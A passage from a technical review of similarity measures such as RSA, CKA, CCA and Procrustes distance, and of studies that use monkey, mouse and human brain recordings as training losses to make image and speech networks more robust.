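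### When collecting brain data pays

Suppose a team has a fixed budget and can buy either labels at a cost of *c_T* each or brain samples at *c_B* each. With a large budget and a positive δ, Lewis and colleagues show that it should buy some brain data only if

$$F = \frac{c_T}{c_B} \cdot \frac{d_x - d_\ell}{d_x} \cdot \frac{\sigma_y^2}{\delta} > 1$$

In the example with unit label noise, if δ is 0.5, *F* is 1.8 times *c_T*/*c_B*, so collecting brain data is worthwhile only if a brain sample costs less than 1.8 times as much as a label. At equal cost, the best mix of brain samples and labels is worth as much as 86,000 extra labels, or about 6% of the ceiling.

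Even when brain data is worth collecting, each additional hour of scanning helps less. With the same δ and a misalignment of 0.05, 1,000 hours of fMRI at one response every two seconds would replace about 940,000 labelled examples, while 10,000 hours would replace only about 1.27 million. Lewis and colleagues conclude that brain data is worth collecting only under narrow conditions, and then as a small auxiliary dataset. In their own fMRI example, which has noisier labels, brain data isn't worth collecting if a brain sample costs 20 times as much as a label.

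The condition on cost doesn't apply to existing public recordings, such as those from the monkeys. They have already been collected, so only their effect on the error matters.

### Limits of the linear theory

Real images don't have independent entries of equal variance, and object recognition isn't a linear task. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and say they chose the settings in their main figures to favour brain data. They also assume that the number of brain features is known and that the strength of the penalty is optimal. They checked the formulas in simulations with only eight input dimensions, because the larger system was not feasible to simulate. The figure of 1.3 million therefore illustrates how the value depends on alignment, but is not a forecast for a real classifier.

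The Deep CCA experiment also differs from the model in two relevant ways. The theory requires at least as many brain samples as input dimensions, but even a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 dimensions, more than the 956 monkey stimuli. The two-stage method learns the brain's directions first and then keeps them fixed, whereas Deep CCA's encoders keep adapting and can themselves produce much of the reduction in the loss.

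## How RSA and CKA work, and what a high score can miss

RSA and CKA compare similarity matrices directly, without encoders or fitted weights that could produce the agreement by themselves. But the highest-variance directions dominate the CKA score, so a network can score near the maximum while lacking weaker signals that the animal needs for its task. CCA has the opposite problem of counting faint, noisy directions as much as strong ones.

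### Correlating two tables of similarities

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in 2008. It starts by computing a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli within each system. A common choice is one minus the correlation between the two activity patterns:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \text{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the row of activity for stimulus *i*. The score is the correlation between the two systems' tables, with each pair of stimuli counted once:

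$$\text{RSA}(X, Y) = \text{corr}\big(D^X_{i<j},\; D^Y_{i<j}\big)$$

The dog, wolf and teapot form only three pairs, compared with 456,490 for the 956 monkey stimuli. Across the three pairs, the brain's cosine similarities correlate with the network's at 0.98. Swapping the brain's responses to the dog and the teapot lowers this correlation to 0.46, but the canonical correlations stay at 1.

RSA is a family of methods. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes it as two choices: how to compare stimuli within a system, and how to compare the resulting tables. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the original proposal was to compare the tables with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. The type of correlation may matter little on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route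 cortical organization* (2025) compared the fMRI responses of people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. Ordinary and Spearman correlations gave almost the same map of agreement between people, and the two maps had a correlation of 0.99 across brain regions.

### The overlap of two kernel matrices

Linear CKA uses dot products between stimuli instead of correlations. If the columns of *X* and *Y* have a mean of zero, the kernel matrices *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ contain the dot products for every pair of stimuli. CKA is the cosine similarity of these two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

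$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle}{\lVert XX^\top \rVert_F\, \lVert YY^\top \rVert_F}$$

The norm with the subscript *F* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and for the dog, wolf and teapot it is 0.93.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator also equals the sum of the squared dot products between every column of *X* and every column of *Y*. Comparing stimuli within each system therefore amounts to comparing units across systems, and CKA depends only on the covariance matrices that CCA uses:

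$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \Sigma_{12} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Sigma_{11} \rVert_F\, \lVert \Sigma_{22} \rVert_F}$$

This formula has no matrix inverse, so CKA still works when a layer has more units than there are images. Rotating a view or multiplying it all by a constant doesn't change the score, but rescaling a single unit does.

### Centring separates RSA from CKA

Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA are largely the same method apart from one step. Suppose that RSA uses squared Euclidean distances and compares the tables by cosine similarity. Each distance is then a combination of dot products:

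$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

Centring a table means subtracting the mean of each row and each column. This removes *K*ᵢᵢ, which is constant along row *i*, and *K*ⱼⱼ, which is constant along column *j*. It leaves −2 times the centred kernel matrix, and the common factor does not affect cosine similarity. RSA with centred distances therefore gives exactly the same score as linear CKA. In the three-image example, the cosine similarity is 0.95 without centring and 0.93 with it.

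The difference can be much larger. In a shorter version of the paper, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (2025), Williams gives an example with three stimuli in which CKA is 0 and uncentred RSA is about 1/3. For example, two systems give these values if one responds to the dog, wolf and teapot with 0, 0 and 1, and the other with 1, 3 and 2. The responses don't correlate at all, so CKA is 0. The squared distances are 0, 1 and 1 in one system and 4, 1 and 1 in the other. Their cosine similarity is 1/3, which is positive only because distances can't be negative. Correlating the distances, the more common form of RSA, gives −1.

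Cloos and colleagues searched for artificial data on which the measures would disagree. Without centring, CKA and two common forms of RSA were mostly independent, so a high score on one did not imply a high score on another. Real data is usually less extreme. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, CKA and RSA scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison across many models in which the two correlated at only 0.64. Conclusions about broad patterns may therefore hold under a different measure even when a ranking of individual models does not.

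### How CKA weights directions by variance

The worked example for CCA had two units with variances 4 and 1, two neurons with variances 9 and 1, and canonical correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. The two covariances between matched pairs were 4.8 and 0.3, so CKA is

$$\frac{4.8^2 + 0.3^2}{\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{23.13}{37.34} \approx 0.62$$

Swapping the neurons' variances gives the first neuron a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. With the canonical correlations unchanged, the covariances become 1.6 and 0.9, and CKA falls to 3.37 / 37.34, or about 0.09, because the unit with the highest variance now matches a neuron with low variance. Even if both correlations were perfect, CKA would be only 0.35 with the swapped variances, compared with 0.99 with the original ones.

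Kornblith and colleagues derive the general rule by splitting each view into its principal components. If *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the components' normalized patterns across stimuli and λᵢ and μⱼ are their variances, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

When both views have the same number of dimensions, setting all the variances to 1, as whitening does, turns this into the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA is therefore a form of CCA that weights each match by the variance in both views. A ridge term interpolates between CCA and CKA. With suitable normalization, the score in the original example rises from 0.365 without a ridge to 0.50 with a ridge of 1, and approaches CKA's 0.62 as the ridge grows.

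It is debatable whether variance should have this influence. Yamins and Nayebi note that copying or rescaling features changes RSA and CKA even if it makes no difference to the task. If the layer in the example contained sixteen copies of its second unit instead of one, CKA would fall from 0.62 to 0.16, even though the information in the layer would be the same. A linear fit can compensate for the copies by reweighting them. Yamins and Nayebi split a similarity matrix into a core that reflects the task and a remainder that reflects such redundancy, and show that the remainder can dominate the comparison. Uneven sampling of neurons can have the same effect as copying.

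### Procrustes distance and normalized Bures similarity

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) connected Procrustes distance to CKA through normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which resembles CKA but adds up singular values where CKA adds up their squares:

$$\text{NBS} = \frac{\lVert \Sigma_{12} \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\text{tr}\,\Sigma_{11}\;\text{tr}\,\Sigma_{22}}}$$

The norm in the numerator is the sum of the singular values of the cross-covariance. For centred data scaled to a total size of 1, the squared Procrustes distance, which uses the best rotation *Q*, is

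$$\min_Q \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F^2 = 2 - 2\,\text{NBS}$$

The angular version of the distance is the arccosine of NBS. Cloos and colleagues rescale it to a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

The rotation needs both views to have the same number of columns. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) reduces both views to the same number of dimensions, at most one fewer than the number of stimuli, and treats how many dimensions to keep as a separate decision in the analysis. Adding columns of zeros to the smaller view would avoid this decision.

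In the example with two neurons, swapping the variances lowers NBS from 0.72 to 0.35, a much smaller fall than CKA's.

To derive how each measure responds to a lost component, Cloos and colleagues compared a dataset with a copy in which random noise of equal variance replaced one principal component. If there are enough samples for the noise to be nearly uncorrelated with the data, replacing component *k* gives

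$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{NBS} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

The loss grows with the square of the component's variance in CKA and in direct proportion to it in NBS. These formulas closely matched the measured scores on five sets of monkey recordings. With three components of variance 10, 1 and 1, the scores are:

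| Replaced by noise | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small component | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Both small components | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| The large component | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

CKA can thus be 0.98 even when two of the three components are missing. The angular Procrustes score falls faster than NBS near the top of the scale because the arccosine is steep there. The mean canonical correlation is the same whether the large component or one small component is missing, which is just as misleading if the small components are noise.

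*Geometric Stability* (2026) removed the largest component from synthetic data, which lowered linear CKA with the original data from 1.0 to 0.27. Procrustes distance responded similarly. The study also split the features into two halves and measured how well their similarity structures agreed. This agreement fell only from 0.981 to 0.955, because the remaining components were spread over both halves. The drop in CKA therefore showed that the data had moved away from the original, not that its internal structure had broken down.

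### Random data with nearly perfect scores

Cloos and colleagues also asked how high a score must be before a model contains the information that the animal's brain uses. They took recordings from five experiments:

| Brain area | Neurons | What a decoder had to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 727 | Whether the monkey had to judge colour or motion |
| Frontal eye field | 1,220 | Whether the monkey had to judge colour or motion |
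| Motor cortex | 141 | Which of eight directions the monkey reached in |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 168 | Which of eight categories an object belonged to |
| V1 and V2 | 205 | Whether an image showed a texture or noise |

They started with random data and optimized it to resemble each recording, using one similarity measure at a time. During the optimization, they trained linear classifiers to read the task variable from the artificial data and tested them on held-out samples. They called a score good once the classifiers' accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to the accuracy with real recordings.

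When Cloos and colleagues optimized artificial data for CKA similarity to the frontal eye field recording, its decoding accuracy never came close to the real recording's, even at scores near the maximum. The same happened with linear regression without regularization or cross-validation. Even with both, the data still lacked task information at the highest scores for some regularization strengths.

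No single threshold for a good score worked across measures or datasets. For the prefrontal recording, the score that counted as good ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 could be good for that recording, but a good score for the frontal eye field was above 0.8. A CKA of 0.9 is therefore not necessarily better than a Procrustes score of 0.7, and even two CKA scores may mean different things if they come from different recordings.

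The order in which the artificial data acquired the recording's components explains much of this. The component with the most variance always appeared first. Optimizing the angular Procrustes score brought in lower-variance components early, whereas with CKA they appeared only at much higher scores. Replacing the recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same variances gave nearly the same order, so how variance is spread across components matters more than anything specific to neurons.

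Cloos and colleagues then optimized pairs of measures together to see which combinations of scores were possible. For the frontal eye field, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but a high CKA score could occur with a wide range of Procrustes scores. Yamins and Nayebi prove that near-perfect CKA guarantees good Procrustes alignment. At a CKA of exactly 1, the views match up to a rotation and a common scale, so every linear decoder works equally well on both. The two results are compatible because a CKA of 0.99 can still occur with a Procrustes score of 0.74, as the three-component example shows.

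Starting from noise shows what kinds of data can score high, but trained networks may rarely end up in such a state. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the components may also depend partly on the optimizer. Their comparison of recurrent networks with two of the recordings is closer to ordinary practice. The measures ranked the networks differently and gave different results on whether most of them beat simple baselines. One baseline kept only each neuron's average time course, which removed all differences between experimental conditions. A network that scores below it resembles the recording less than data with no information about the task.

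### Testing the measures against behaviour

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They tested CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA on the language model BERT, mostly using copies trained from different random starts.

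In one test they deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and checked how well a linear classifier could still tell positive from negative sentences. They counted a measure as detecting the deletion once the deletion changed its score more than training from a new random start did. For BERT's last layer, CKA detected the deletion only after 97% of the components were gone and accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and projection-weighted CCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

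Projection-weighted CCA was instead too sensitive to random initialization. It found a greater distance between the seventh layers of two differently initialized copies than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization mostly affects unimportant components, and that CCA gives these too much weight.

They then measured how well each measure's distances tracked differences in accuracy. The table shows some of the rank correlations, where higher is better:

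| What differed between networks | Accuracy on | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Random start and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

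Procrustes distance always performed close to the best measure, while CKA and CCA each did clearly worse in at least one case. For image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization, CKA and Procrustes distance had almost no correlation with accuracy on corrupted images (0.04 and 0.06, respectively). Similarity computed on clean images can therefore be almost useless for predicting robustness, the benefit researchers most often seek from brain-data losses.

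*Similarity of Neural Network Models* reviews comparisons of similarity measures. When researchers deleted units from image classifiers, Procrustes distance and CKA tracked the change in the classifiers' behaviour better than CCA measures did. No measure was consistently best across all the tests.

### Changing CKA without changing the output

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, examined what happens when some of the points in a representation move together. Suppose that two copies of a layer are identical except for one stimulus, which moves further and further away in one copy. If the stimulus originally had a typical distance from the mean, the CKA between the copies approaches

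$$\frac{\sqrt{d_\text{eff}}}{n-1}, \qquad d_\text{eff} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension *d*eff estimates how many components contribute substantially to the variance. With 956 stimuli and an effective dimension of 25, a single image would lower CKA from 1 to about 0.005 and NBS to about 0.03. All but one of the canonical correlations would remain at 1.

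The same happens if a whole class of images moves. Davari and colleagues prove that the class can move in a direction that leaves the boundary between it and the other images, and the margin on either side, unchanged. The same linear classifier then works equally well before and after the move, but CKA can fall sharply. The shift also has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to it.

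These limits require very large shifts, which training may seldom produce. But Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few dominant images caused the high CKA scores between late layers of large networks. They also trained networks to reach chosen CKA values, high or low, with almost no change in the networks' behaviour. So neither a high nor a low score reliably shows whether two networks differ in ways that affect their behaviour.

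### The case for weighting by variance

Giving strong directions more influence over the score may be justified. Kornblith and colleagues argue that the distances between images in a network's activations, which depend mostly on the large components, are meaningful. They cite methods that transfer the style of one picture to another by comparing such activations. Networks trained on ten classes from different random starts shared about ten dimensions in their last hidden layer, mainly those with the most variance.

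CKA also detected a real fault in one of their networks, which was eight times as deep as the original. More than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. Linear classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures on vision models. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance were among the best at separating trained from untrained models and at matching differences in behaviour. Yamins and Nayebi object that many of the models had random filters and performed poorly. They predict that linear regression will match differences in behaviour better than CKA among networks that all perform a hard task well, but they haven't tested this.

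CKA and CCA can also be understood as measures of how well the best linear decoders for the two systems agree, averaged over many possible tasks. CCA allows the decoders weights of any size, while CKA heavily penalizes large weights. If later brain areas can't amplify faint signals much, CKA is the more realistic choice. But networks often represent simple features more strongly than complex ones even when a task needs both, so a feature's variance is only a rough guide to its importance.

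### Consequences for a training loss

If CKA is used as the loss for matching brain data, a network can get most of the possible score by matching only the strongest component of the recordings. If the components have variances of 10, 1 and 1, the strongest accounts for 100/102, or 98%, of the score for a full match. The weaker components then provide little gradient, which the classification loss could easily outweigh. If the strongest component reflects something like the image's overall contrast, the network may learn little about object recognition from the recordings.

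A network can also raise CKA by rescaling its units. In the swapped example with perfect correlations, changing the variances of the two units from 4 and 1 to 1 and 9 would raise CKA from 0.35 to 1 without adding any information, and the next layer could undo the change. CCA would already be at its maximum, so training on it would not encourage this rescaling. A single image with an unusually strong response in the recordings could also dominate the CKA loss in every batch that contains it.

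According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), CCA becomes sensitive to small disturbances when a view's largest and smallest variances differ greatly, as they do in recordings with many low-variance components. Because the gradient is largest for the pairs of directions that correlate least, a CCA loss can push the network to memorize the noise in these components.

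Procrustes distance and CCA with a strong ridge lie between these extremes, but both still use variance as a stand-in for reliability. This can favor a large component driven by changes in the animal's alertness over a small one that responds to the image in the same way every time. A loss could instead weight each component by the share of its variance that comes from the image, estimated from repeated presentations.

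## Training on similarity matrices, CKA or predicted responses

Other losses based on brain data match similarity matrices or train the network to predict each neuron's response. With several of these losses, training on real recordings has outperformed training on shuffled ones more clearly than it did with Deep CCA, mostly in tests on noisy or distorted images. Gains in ordinary classification accuracy have been small, and accuracy fell in the largest study.

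### Weighting mouse neurons by reliability

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, gave reliable neurons more influence over the similarity matrix. They showed awake mice 5,100 grey-scale photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1 with a two-photon microscope, which detects activity from the light of a fluorescent marker. A hundred of the photographs appeared ten times each. For each neuron *a*, these repeats give a weight

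$$w_a = \frac{\sigma_a}{\eta_a}$$

where σ*ₐ* is the standard deviation of the neuron's average response across images and η*ₐ* is its typical standard deviation across repeats of one image. Li and colleagues multiplied every response by this weight. A dot product multiplies two such responses, so a neuron with a weight of 2 counts 16 times as much as an equally active neuron with a weight of 0.5.

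The other 5,000 photographs appeared only once, and similarities from single presentations were too noisy to train on. Noise makes the response vectors longer but on average adds nothing to their dot products, so it shrinks the similarities towards zero. If noise contributes as much squared length as the signal, a true similarity of 0.8 appears as about 0.4. Among the repeated photographs, single-presentation similarities correlated at only 0.39 with the averaged ones.

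Li and colleagues therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response from the image, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. Similarities computed from these predictions correlated at 0.73 with the averaged ones. They gave less weight to neurons that the network predicted poorly.

The loss for a pair of images *i* and *j* is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = \left[ \text{arctanh}\, S^{\text{net}}_{ij} - \text{arctanh}\, S^{\text{brain}}_{ij} \right]^2$$

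where both terms use cosine similarity after subtracting the mean response. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so a mismatch between 0.85 and 0.95 costs about 32 times as much as one between 0.1 and 0.2. The network's similarity is a weighted average over five layers of an 18-layer classifier, ResNet-18, and training also adjusts the five weights. Apart from these five weights, only the classifier can change to reduce the loss.

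The similarity loss raised accuracy on noisy images from CIFAR-10. At the highest noise level, the classifier was about 50% accurate with the mouse data and 20% without, though the mouse data slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. A shuffled similarity matrix also helped, but much less. So did similarities from the layer of the artificial network VGG-19 that earlier work had found to resemble V1 most closely.

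The VGG-19 control is the more informative of the two because its similarities depend on what the images show. Its result suggests that similarities from an ordinary network are not enough for robustness. However, Attias and colleagues later got about the same robustness from rounded pixel similarities, so the targets don't have to come from a brain.

Similarities from the raw recordings did not improve robustness nearly as much as those from the predictive network. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the recordings. Some of the benefit may also have come from the predictive network itself, since they regularized it heavily and it may favour smooth, coarse features whichever neurons it is trained to predict. Fitting the same network to simulated neurons would help separate the two explanations.

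### Why average similarity matters

Federer and colleagues gave all their monkey V1 neurons equal weight and did not subtract the mean response. They averaged the similarity matrices of the ten recording sessions and penalized the squared differences from the classifier's matrix:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda M, \qquad M = \sum_{i,j} \left( S^{\text{brain}}_{ij} - S^{\text{net}}_{ij} \right)^2$$

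During training they kept readjusting λ so that the second term stayed at a fixed fraction *r* of the first. A fraction of 0.1 worked best, and a constant λ worked less well. With this rule, λ equals *r* times the classification loss divided by *M*, so the gradient of the brain term is

$$r\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\, \frac{\nabla M}{M} = r\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\, \nabla \log M$$

Dividing by *M* keeps the brain term influential as the match improves, whereas the Deep CCA gradient fades as the correlations approach 1.

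The way Federer and colleagues shuffled the recordings may explain why shuffled recordings helped almost as much as real ones and more than random numbers. They shuffled each neuron separately, which removes all information about the images but keeps each neuron's average response. If half the neurons always respond with 1 and the other half with 0, every pair of images has a similarity of 1, both before and after shuffling. Random numbers with the same overall mean and standard deviation, both 0.5, give similarities of only about 0.5.

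Federer and colleagues' squared-error loss penalizes such a difference in the average level of similarity, whereas ordinary RSA would ignore it because a correlation subtracts the mean of each table. The classifier can therefore learn from their loss how similar images should be on average, which shuffled recordings convey nearly as well as real ones. Li and colleagues removed most of this average by subtracting the mean response, and their shuffled control did much worse than real recordings. The subtraction is only one possible reason for the different results, because the two studies also used different animals, numbers of neurons and tests.

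Federer and colleagues also mislabeled 10% to 50% of the training images. Classifiers trained with V1 data performed better than the baseline, but so did those trained with random numbers that had V1's statistics. Brain data also improved VGG-16, a much larger classifier.

The benefit depended on the layer. Training CORnet-Z's later blocks to match V1 recordings lowered accuracy, as did training the deeper layers to match V4 and IT recordings. Federer and colleagues caution that they may not have found the right settings for V4 and IT. They also suggest that features in early layers transfer more easily between tasks, which matters when the images shown to the monkeys differ from those the classifier must label.

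### CKA with recordings from inferior temporal cortex

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) had more success with IT, using CKA as the loss. According to Kapitonova and Ball, matching IT made the networks agree more with human behaviour and resist adversarial attacks better.

CKA's gradient has the same form as Deep CCA's. Let *K̂* and *L̂* be the centred kernel matrices of the network and the brain, each divided by its norm, and let *X* be the centred activations. Then

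$$\frac{\partial\, \text{CKA}}{\partial X} = \frac{2}{\lVert XX^\top \rVert_F} \left( \hat L - \text{CKA} \cdot \hat K \right) X$$

The matrix in brackets is a residual, the part of the brain's similarities that the network's similarities don't predict. The gradient moves the network's activations for the dog and wolf pictures towards each other if their residual is positive, and apart if it is negative.

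This loss needs no encoders, so only the classifier can change to improve the match. Its weakness is that the strongest components of the recordings dominate *L̂*.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* tested whether robust networks resemble IT more than ordinary networks do, as one might expect if resembling IT makes a network robust. It used nine networks fine-tuned on adversarial examples and compared, image by image, the decisions a classifier would make from the activity of each network or brain area. The robust networks were no more similar to monkey V4 and IT than ordinary networks were, and they were much less similar to ordinary networks than ordinary networks were to each other.

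*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports a different result with linear predictions of brain responses. Adversarial training improved a ResNet-152's predictions, and the trained network did especially well on datasets dominated by early visual areas. The two results are compatible if adversarial training mainly makes early features more brain-like. They also suggest that a network can become robust without becoming more like IT, so a gain in robustness alone is weak evidence that a brain-data loss has worked as intended.

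### Predicting the responses of V1 neurons

Another option is to attach a readout to one layer and train the network to predict each neuron's response. Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, did this with 458 V1 neurons from two awake macaques. The monkeys saw 24,075 grey-scale photographs for 120 milliseconds each, about 25 times as many images as Pirlot and colleagues used.

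The readout learns a position in the image for each neuron and a weight for every filter at that position. It can therefore handle neurons that respond to only part of the visual field, which addresses one of Pirlot and colleagues' objections to similarity matrices. The layer can also contain features that no recorded neuron has, because the loss only requires the layer to predict the neurons' responses.

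Safarani and colleagues first fitted a network to the recordings and used it to predict how the neurons would respond to all 100,000 training photographs in Tiny ImageNet, a classification dataset with 200 classes. They then trained VGG-19 to classify these photographs and reproduce the predicted responses. Using predictions gave every photograph both a label and a response without trial-to-trial noise.

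The joint loss contains two trainable numbers, σ_c and σ_n, that set the balance between the tasks:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\sigma_c^2} + \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}}{2\sigma_n^2} + \log \sigma_c + \log \sigma_n$$

Here the second loss is the mean squared error of the predicted responses. Setting the derivatives with respect to σ_c and σ_n to zero gives σ_c² = 2ℒ_CE and σ_n² = ℒ_MSE. Each of the first two terms then equals one half, and what remains is

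$$\tfrac{1}{2} \log \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \tfrac{1}{2} \log \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \text{constant}$$

Halving either loss now has the same effect on the objective, whatever the units, so nobody has to choose a weight by hand. Federer and colleagues' rule has a similar effect. Its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of log ℒ_CE + *r* log *M*, so with *r* at 0.1 the brain data had a tenth of the relative weight it has here.

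Safarani and colleagues tested the classifier on 14 kinds of image distortion, each at five levels of severity, with five random starts. Training with monkey data improved robustness to nine of the 14 distortions. The improvements were mostly for noise, blur and digital distortions such as compression. Robustness did not improve for the weather group, which includes snow and fog. Training with shuffled responses gave no benefit.

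They also varied the proportion of brain data in training. Networks that predicted V1 better were more robust, even after allowing for accuracy on clean images. The slope of this relationship was 54.7 with real responses and 0.26 with shuffled ones.

The shuffled control means something different here than in the Deep CCA experiment. Pirlot and colleagues' encoders had enough weights to memorize 956 mismatched responses. A linear readout can hardly memorize 100,000, so it does best by predicting each neuron's mean, which requires nothing from the classifier. The control is therefore close to training without a brain loss. It shows that the targets have to be related to the images, but not that they have to come from a brain.

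Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained an artificial network on distorted images, then used its responses to clean images as targets in place of the monkey data. The new classifier became almost as robust as the network that supplied the targets, although it saw no distorted images during training. Response prediction can evidently transfer robustness from any source that has it. Safarani and colleagues did not include a control with targets from an ordinary, non-robust network, which would show how much of the benefit is due to V1.

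To examine what the monkey-trained network had learned, they searched for an image with limited total contrast that reproduced the trained layer's response to a noisy photograph as closely as possible. The resulting images emphasized edges and object boundaries and contained less background noise than those from the baseline. Giving the noisy photograph the same mix of spatial frequencies left more of the noise, so a preference for low frequencies is unlikely to explain all of the effect.

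### Speech and audio models

Researchers have since applied response prediction to pretrained models of speech and sound. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI recordings and found that this improved the models' understanding of meaning. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, trained on several people's responses together, which improved the prediction of brain activity and performance on semantic tasks. Freteault and colleagues (2025) tuned auditory networks on large amounts of fMRI data from individual people, and the networks improved on several other audio tasks.

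These gains are in task performance, which has hardly improved in the image studies. One possible reason is that speech models learn mostly from sound, while brain responses to speech also reflect its meaning. An image classifier already learns about categories from its labels, so brain data may have less to add. Earlier work on text is consistent with this. When Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT on brain recordings from people reading a chapter of a book, the model's performance on language tasks stayed about the same.

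Kapitonova and Ball describe two 2026 studies that continue the work on images. Lu and colleagues trained networks to predict EEG responses, which brought the networks closer to human brain activity and behaviour. Chen and colleagues matched the structure of image representations to that of fMRI responses and improved generalization across visual categories.

### Frozen readouts on six datasets

Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers on six datasets of spikes, fMRI, EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. They first fitted a linear readout from one layer to every recorded channel. Then they froze the readouts and trained only the classifier:

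$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ImageNet}} + 100\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{neural}}$$

The neural loss is the mean squared prediction error. Because the readouts are frozen, training can reduce this loss only by changing the classifier, whereas Deep CCA's encoders can reduce their loss by adjusting their own weights.

After fine-tuning, they fitted new readouts and tested them on held-out images from eight datasets. For ViT-S, a small vision Transformer, the average correlation with brain responses, corrected for the noise ceiling, rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Correlation also rose and accuracy fell for four other classifiers. The largest increase in correlation was from 0.539 to 0.547.

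The increases are tiny, but they carried over to other data. For ViT-S, the average gain was 0.011 on the dataset used for fine-tuning, 0.006 on others recorded with the same method and 0.005 on those recorded with a different method. Shuffling the pairs of images and responses lowered the scores, including on datasets not used for fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the classifiers had learned something about brain responses in general. The Deep CCA experiment did not test for this.

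The drop in accuracy bears on the question that motivated Pirlot and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, the more accurate classifiers also predicted brain responses better, with a correlation of 0.67 among ImageNet models that were at least 40% accurate. Fine-tuning on brain data improved the classifiers' predictions of brain responses but lowered their accuracy, so the correlation across models doesn't mean that making a classifier more brain-like will make it more accurate. The result may be different for classifiers trained from scratch, since the fine-tuned ones had already been optimized for ImageNet and almost any further change could reduce their accuracy.

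Alignment increased more with recordings from later visual areas than with those from early areas. Gokce and colleagues suggest that later layers can compensate for changes in early ones, which would limit the effect of a loss on the V1 block. On most datasets, alignment also increased more for ViT-S than for the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S.

Alignment improved with more brain data and showed no sign of levelling off, except on one noisy EEG dataset, where fine-tuning slightly lowered it. But training length was measured in passes through the brain data, so larger datasets probably also meant more weight updates. Too much training lowered the average score, which fell by 0.058 with a learning rate fifty times higher and five times as many passes.

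Changing the readout had a larger effect than changing the classifier. With the classifier unchanged, replacing linear readouts with one that shared an attention module across subjects raised the average score on six datasets from 0.516 to 0.527, nearly twice the gain from fine-tuning ViT-S. Researchers who train both parts together therefore need to check which one produced an improvement.

### Linear CCA with a behavioural control

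The CCA loss that Kapitonova and Ball used to train networks to control a simulated arm is the closest relative of Deep CCA among the recent methods. At training step *i*, the total loss is

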